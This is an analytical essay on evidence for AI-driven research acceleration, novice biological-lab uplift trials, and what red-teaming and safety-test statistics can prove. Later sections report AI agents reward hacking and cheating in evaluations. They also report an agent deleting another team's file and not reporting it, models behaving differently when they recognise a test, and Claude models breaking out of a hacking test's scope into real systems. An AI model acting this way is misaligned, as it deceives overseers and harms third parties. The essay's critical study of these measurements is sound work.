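At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of research labour could double total progress by itself, while at an elasticity of one, 40 times the labour would more than quintuple it. But at four times the labour, the two models multiply progress by 1.5 and 1.8, which would be very hard to tell apart in real data. A good fit between one model and today's progress is therefore little basis for ruling out the other when forecasting a laboratory whose research is mostly automated. For this reason, Greenblatt limits the simple formula to increases of less than about 30 times.

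Compute is also growing. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's model makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year (3^0.45), even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be going about five times as fast. AI labour would account for only a doubling, which would just reach Anthropic's threshold. But the fivefold figure leaves out diminishing returns. As the easier discoveries run out, a laboratory needs growing inputs just to keep improving its models at the same rate.

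Human judgement may limit AI research as much as chips do, because it determines which experiments get the chips. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. If models get better at choosing experiments, each chip will contribute more to research, so compute will also be less of a limit.

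### Looking for acceleration in the capability trend

Anthropic can no longer use task-level tests to determine whether a model is near the threshold. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human standard on every task in the company's older set of automated research tests. On one task, it made a small model's training code 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

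Anthropic therefore also measures the pace of progress directly. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test difficulty and test-taker ability on a single scale. It plots the scores of its best models by date, fits one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of two means that the score rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

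For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the breakpoint. The trend had steepened by about as much as the threshold requires, or more. Anthropic concluded that AI wasn't the cause after interviewing the people responsible for the advances it could identify, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. These interviews are the most direct evidence on whether AI was the cause, but outsiders can't check them because the company considers the details too sensitive to publish.

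Anthropic also argued that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would be due to earlier models, not the one it was assessing. Greenblatt replies that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up more.

Later models have made a lasting acceleration look less likely. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in 2026, Anthropic reports that its newest models are above the old trend line by about the same margin as Mythos Preview. If the pace had permanently doubled, they should have risen further above the line. Anthropic now regards Mythos Preview as a one-time jump. However, the test isn't very sensitive, since the three most recent models scored 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0, each with a margin of error spanning roughly ten points. Anthropic's other measures showed no sustained doubling due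 to AI, but it has not published many of them and says they would be slow to show a recent change.

A straight trend line also proves less than Anthropic originally claimed. The April system card used the trend to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if progress as a whole isn't accelerating, AI can't be accelerating it. That holds only if progress would have continued at the same pace without AI. Yet the Mythos 5.1 card says that using recent models internally has been a key factor in maintaining the current pace. Suppose research had become so much harder that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI made up the difference. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the line would still be straight.

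### Google DeepMind's faster releases

It is just as hard to tell how much AI has sped up progress at Google DeepMind. In an interview published on November 29, 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs on its own.

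The interview is weak evidence that the underlying pace of progress has changed. Kavukcuoglu credited AI with a faster launch schedule, among other things, and Google did release four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. But those models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release more versions of one generation without improving its best model any faster. Kavukcuoglu also has an interest in presenting Google's tools as powerful.

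Kavukcuoglu could be right about AI's contribution even if Gemini's capabilities were improving no faster than before. AI may have done much of the work behind the Gemini 4 models while compute and human judgement limited what the extra work could achieve. Progress might also have slowed without AI. To measure how much AI sped up progress, DeepMind would have to estimate how fast Gemini would have improved without it, which a release schedule doesn't measure.

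## From laboratory uplift trials to the risk of a biological attack

AI companies also use task-level tests to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. Nobody can run experiments with real attacks, so developers and governments rely on question sets, planning exercises and laboratory trials with harmless materials. Each covers only some of the steps needed to cause an epidemic.

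### Attack risk as a product

A simple model of the expected harm in a year is

expected deaths = N × a × P × H

Here N is the number of people willing to attack who have the basic means to try, a is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and H is the average number of deaths from a successful attempt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 such people and each has a 1 percent chance of trying each year, which makes an average of two attempts a year. To succeed, an attempt needs a workable plan (50 percent manage this), materials (20 percent), successful laboratory work (5 percent) and a release (20 percent). Multiplying the four gives a P of 0.1 percent, so two attempts a year lead to one successful attack every 500 years on average. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths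 a year.

In this example, if AI doubles the chance of success in the laboratory from 5 to 10 percent, the expected toll doubles to 400. Perfect planning would also only double it, because half of the attempts already get past that step. AI could also change the other terms. If attacks start to look feasible and twice as many people try, doubling P quadruples the toll.

Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the correct overall rate only if each rate is measured among people who passed all the earlier steps. Studies usually report the average for everyone, and multiplying those averages can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 100 people attempt two steps, and ten of them can pass step A and ten can pass step B. AI then enables ten more people to pass step A.

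| Who can pass each step | Pass both without AI | Pass both with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The two abilities are unrelated | 1 | 2 |
| The same ten people pass both, and AI helps people who fail B | 10 | 10 |
| Different people pass A and B, and AI helps those who pass B | 0 | 10 |

The averages are identical in all three rows, so a study of step A alone would find the same doubling each time. But the increase in the number of people who pass both steps ranges from zero to ten. It depends on whether the people AI helps pass step A can also pass step B.

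### From beating experts to helping novices

Models have overtaken most specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to METR. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models scored up to 60 percent above its expert baseline on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks. They also ran one model's instructions on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly.

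A novice with a model can't necessarily do what a virologist does, because the novice has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and then do the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how well novices use the models, but without any laboratory work. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult questions and computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from mid-2025.

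Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5 percent without models and 28 percent with them, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. These scores look low partly because a question counted as correct only if the person identified every true statement in a list.

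Some details of the study make it a weaker guide to what a determined novice could do. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten worked. On a long virology design task, the group with models did no better than the group without (53 against 58 percent). Zhang and colleagues had left out part of the instructions by mistake. Both groups had also received the key scientific paper, so the researchers suspect that the task tested how well people read it, not whether they could find it. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may come from faster searching, which matters less to someone with months to spare.

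Models working alone often did better than novices using them, as in Merali's experiment with consultants. Novices could therefore do better by learning to trust the models more, even without a new model.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory, but writing a protocol that works in competent hands is different from carrying it out. The institute also says novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many succeed without it.

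### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of what novices can do in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' misuse filters off. The others could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

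The five tasks used materials that are safe to handle to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, because someone who failed any one of them would not produce a virus. Active Site reports the results for each task in its summary of the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
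| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial's figures show why averages can't simply be multiplied. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had passed all three core tasks. If success at producing the virus were unrelated to success at assembling the DNA, about 2 percent of the internet group and 3 percent of the model group would have passed all three. In fact, 6.6 and 5.2 percent did, so the same people tended to succeed at both. Dropouts explain part of this. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and only four of them passed even the cell-growing task.

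The product of the averages also wrongly predicts more complete successes with models than without, whereas the trial recorded slightly fewer.

### How much the trial could detect

Four people succeeded in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the comparison group (6.6 percent). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

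Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of participants would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who says it "found no uplift" should add that it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

Most of the other measures favour the group that used the models. People in that group passed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step.

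Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated a multiplier of only 1.32, compared with the 2.9 that cubing 1.42 would give. This is partly because the models didn't help people finish the DNA assembly, which everyone had to pass.

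The results of a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory are consistent with anything from no uplift to a large uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed on that attempt anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

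Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should stop seeking statistical significance and record in detail how AI helps or misleads people. That is reasonable advice for a study of ten people. But a risk estimate also requires knowing how often the help makes a difference, which such records don't show.

### Why the novices failed

One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. If that is the main barrier, models that write better text won't do much to remove it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks and found a different problem in the DNA task.

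Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several materials, with the right ones among them. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

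Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the wrong choices to bad advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people in the model group requested materials. If all 60 had chosen well and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have passed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right materials despite bad advice may also have been better at the laboratory work.

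*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a test of experimental design, found that leading models can perform many of the individual operations but still don't reliably combine them into a complete, workable plan. The failed plans usually looked complete and well argued but contained errors that only an experienced biologist would notice. This is a bigger problem for novices than for experts, and testing one operation at a time would not reveal it.

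In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They say people pick up basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard because it depends on practice.

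If novices can learn the basics from videos, AI adds less, but the danger without AI is also greater than people assumed. Uplift is the difference between two success rates, so it can be small whether the risk is low or high. The 6.6 percent who completed the core tasks without AI are as relevant to the level of risk as the lack of a difference between the groups.

A real attack would be harder than the trial's tasks in some ways. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and the virus they produced is generally easier to make than influenza. But a determined attacker could spend more than the trial's 156 hours, and could learn to use the models better than the participants, who had four hours of training. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

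### What forecasters concluded

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came out.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
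| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but the ranking appears robust.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's results. Of the 65 forecasters who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A change of this size is reasonable for a noisy result about one part of the problem.

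Parry and colleagues then asked about imaginary future trials. The median risk estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with models completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A fivefold rise in laboratory success, from 5 to 25 percent, therefore only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. The three answers lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a fixed risk of about 0.19 percent plus 0.022 percentage points for each percentage point of novice success. The fixed part would cover accidents, governments and experts who don't need the help. Survey medians needn't follow any formula, but this one shows how the risk from novices can rise in proportion to their success while the total risk rises by a much smaller factor.

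Forecasters have reacted more strongly to a benchmark. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold increase, whereas the other panel thought that a fivefold gain in real laboratory success would roughly double the risk. One would expect the laboratory result to matter more, because it is much closer to the harm. The panels and questions differed, but the 46 experts may have assumed that high test scores would carry over to the laboratory.

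Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher and a senior author of the Active Site trial, has tried to make the conversion from capability to risk explicit in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In its model, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an implied toll of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

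The trial can't rule out a rise of that size on its own tasks. The top of its confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6 percent, which is about 17 percent, or 11 points higher. But the trial's tasks are easier than the one in Righetti's model, and Righetti's result also depends on AI helping with planning.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Most of this research concerns novices. By mid-2026 researchers had published about 11 trials comparing people with and without AI on biology tasks. Only the Active Site and Los Alamos trials took place in a laboratory, and neither included experienced biologists.

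Critics of the focus on beginners argue that experts will benefit earlier, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Years before models can take a beginner through a whole project, they may already be helping trained people past the one step they couldn't do. The critics also point out that past attackers had training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

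The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would carry out an attack if they could, and the chances of success are as follows. All the numbers are invented except the rough group sizes.

| Group | People | Willing to attack | Chance of success each | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biology training | 300 million | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
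| Biology degree | 3 million | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 |
| Specialists | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 67 | 0.003 |

With these numbers, the three groups contribute equally, so the group whose chance of success AI multiplies most becomes the main source of risk. Novices have the most room for improvement. If their chance rose to 1 in 10,000, their contribution would be ten times as large. A trial of 153 people could not detect that change by counting complete successes, because there would almost certainly be none in either arm.

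Two trials provide some evidence about which group gains most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, experts' written answers improved by 0.88 points out of ten for accuracy and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written plan with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, and even the best plans weren't fully workable. Both trials tested only writing, so, like the novice studies before Active Site, they don't show whether the gains carry over to laboratory work.

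The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, while specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed and breadth. The third row of the earlier table of steps A and B represents people who lack only one skill, and everyone AI helps in that row completes both steps. There are also many such people. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, a figure Jia and colleagues cite to show how common basic laboratory skills are.

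Experts could also use AI to attempt things nobody could do before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let skilled users test and improve far more designs. This would raise H, the harm per attack, as well as P. A trial that measures how many people complete an established procedure can't detect this effect.

Reports of real use help only a little. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September, all involving scientists. That fits the argument about experts, but scientists also do most of the biological research done with Claude, and the cases don't establish that any of the scientists meant harm.

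### What developers and governments do with the results

Righetti writes in a METR essay that the Active Site result should lower risk estimates somewhat but not replace other evidence. The result gives a baseline for unaided novices, which experts had disagreed about, so a future finding of, say, 15 extra percentage points will be much easier to interpret. But it covers only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. It also measures the model and its user together, so it may underestimate what people will achieve once they have learned to use the model or someone has built better tools around it.

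Large trials are also slow. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. That works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good filters take months to develop.

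Anthropic acted on weaker evidence than a laboratory trial. According to Zhang and colleagues, models notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon in the company's own tests, and this contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. Earlier studies of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. Acting on such small studies can still make sense, because filters that turn out to be unnecessary do far less harm than an epidemic. Justifying a precaution takes less evidence than claiming that attacks have become more likely.

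The AI company Reflection used a small trial to help judge the risk of releasing its model Beam. In the trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and experts graded the plans. Reflection acknowledges that the trial doesn't measure laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

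Other researchers want developers to agree on a threshold before they see any results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the relative increase in an attacker's capability over what other public resources allow. It covers only weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties, and takes into account how reliably a model's instructions work for different users. Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. But a relative increase doesn't show how large the risk is, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds much less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance.

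A trial's estimate of added risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, while Active Site compared models with the internet. If an attacker could use Kimi K3 anyway, Reflection's comparison is the right way to judge what Beam's release would add. But if every developer makes the same comparison, and each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent over the best one already available, each release will look minor even though the chance will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases. To detect that rise, someone has to keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what novices could do with the internet alone in 2025.

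## From safety tests of a model to the safety of a deployed system

The danger from a capable model also depends on whether it refuses harmful requests and follows its instructions once millions of people are using it. Developers test this before release by attacking the model themselves or by running it on a fixed set of prompts. They then draw conclusions about a deployed system that handles far more requests than any test includes.

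### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, no matter how many later attempts the model refuses. The attack does not show how often such failures will occur after release or how much harm they will cause.

The results of a single red-teaming effort can support very different failure rates, depending on whether one counts attempts, participants or models. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people win prizes for breaking models' safeguards. A 2025 challenge with the UK AI Security Institute produced 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent competition figures of 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26 percent) broke a model at least once. In the November 2026 challenge, participants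 broke all 24 models, so the failure rate by model was 100 percent, though the most resistant model failed in only 0.3 percent of attempts.

Assuming that attempts are independent is not a valid way to convert one of these rates into another. If every message had a 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94 percent of the time. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet three-quarters of them never succeeded. Many probably sent only a few messages, but skill and choice of target probably matter too.

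To estimate how many attacks will succeed after release, a developer needs

successes per day = uses per day × share of uses that are attacks × chance that an attack succeeds

Suppose a product has 100 million uses a day, one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and 2.8 percent of those attempts succeed. That makes 28 successes a day. Red teaming helps estimate only the success rate, and real attackers may be more or less skilled than people competing for prizes. The harm depends on what each attacker does next. In the biological case, an attacker whose request succeeds still has to do the laboratory work.

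### What a clean result proves

Suppose instead that a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

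| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be below this bound, and may even be zero. But 10,000 clean trials can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 100,000. A model with the higher rate would pass the test 90 percent of the time and then fail 1,000 times a day once deployed. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the failures are embarrassing, like rude replies, or catastrophic, like usable weapon designs.

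Test prompts are seldom independent, because testers write many of them as variations on a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey sampling:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 10,000 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises to about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 failures a day. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is.

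A failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which used 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts, or 1.2 percent, led to at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the rate per response. It could be anywhere from 0.24 percent (4 of 1,640), if each of the four prompts produced one bad response, to 1.2 percent, if all five responses were bad each time.

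Corrections of this kind don't help unless the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 10,000 prompts are in English, and the model fails 10 percent of the time in a language that accounts for 1 percent of its use. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, more than three times the upper bound from the test. Running another million English prompts would make the bound lower and even more misleading.

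Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, since the test prompts are meant to imitate those of attackers rather than ordinary users. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

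Even testing a model on a perfect copy of real traffic might not be enough to show that it is safe once deployed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

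### Which failure rates a test can address

Objections like these have led some researchers to conclude that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur disagrees, and argues that a benchmark's value depends on how rare the failure is. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model fails at rate p, and that it fails at a lower rate rp. With r = 0.5, the safer model fails half as often. After n trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the riskier hypothesis are multiplied by

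Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

When p is small, this is close to e^(−np(1 − r)). To cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, a developer therefore needs about

n = ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

trials. With r = 0.5, cutting the odds tenfold takes about 460 clean trials if the riskier rate is 1 in 100, but about 46,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for the first job and about 90 times too small for the second. The derivation is correct, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and decades old.

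Kaur also concludes that no feasible benchmark can provide useful reassurance about the rarest failures. This conclusion depends on comparing a failure rate with one half as high, and on assuming that the budget allows at most 100,000 trials. Under those choices, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Comparing the higher rate with zero instead would take only half as many trials. That comparison or a larger budget would let benchmarks provide useful reassurance about rarer failures, but not about failures as rare as one in a billion.

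Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. For 520 trials, this happens when the failure rate under the riskier hypothesis is above 0.13 percent. The arithmetic is right, but above 0.27 percent, as Kaur mentions, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, the riskier model would fail about five times and the safer one two or three times, so exactly one failure fits the safer model better. The two results favour different hypotheses, with the clean one stronger, only when the rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. At higher rates, the claim means only that no failures is stronger evidence of safety than one failure.

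Skilled red teaming can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts, but a high success rate on unsafe models isn't enough by itself, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how often the team breaks safe ones. Suppose a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.1/0.9). If the team instead breaks 85 percent of safe models, the same failure cuts the odds by only a third (0.10/0.15).

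To know how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is safe, developers have to try the same procedure on models they know to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the results. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

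### A failure rate belongs to a set of scenarios

The same model can fail often in one test and rarely in another. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter or the scoring of a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose or crosses a boundary. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in an average of 62.8 percent.

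*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The estimates are imprecise: Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise, so it is good evidence that the two models behave differently in these scenarios.

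Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate of 62.8 percent is an average that gives each of Gray Swan's scenarios the same weight. A company using the model may see a different rate, because its work has its own mix of tasks and opportunities to cheat. Suppose model A always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, while model B cheats 4 percent of the time in each. Both score 4 percent. But a company using A would see it cheat every time if all its work resembled that one scenario, and never if none of it did.

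The ranking can also change with the kind of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Published cheating rates for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, range from under 1 percent to over a third. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and another that found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Its own tests of 22 models found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. The lowest and highest rates differ partly because one is a share of logs and the other a share of successful attempts. In the 22-model tests, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15 percent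 of all attempts.

The remaining difference could come from the models, the rules or the methods of detection. The lowest figure comes from the American standards agency NIST, which warns that its numbers cover what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

Cheating in a capability evaluation can show developers a way in which a model may cause harm, but it can also make them overestimate what the model can do. The UK's AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

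Incidents outside the test environment are even harder to turn into rates. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

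In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also describes searching its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It then found a fourth in transcripts it had missed, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and found the same four, or one per 120 million.

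In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had no apparent chance to reach a real system, and only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to warrant a closer look. Adding millions of harmless transcripts to the denominator lowers the rate without making the model safer. Anthropic's figures and the institute's also cover different models and test conditions, so none of these rates predicts how often a customer's agent will do something similar.

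Some collections of incidents can't be used to estimate how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many uses the incidents came from. For example, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. These reports can still help developers decide what to test for.

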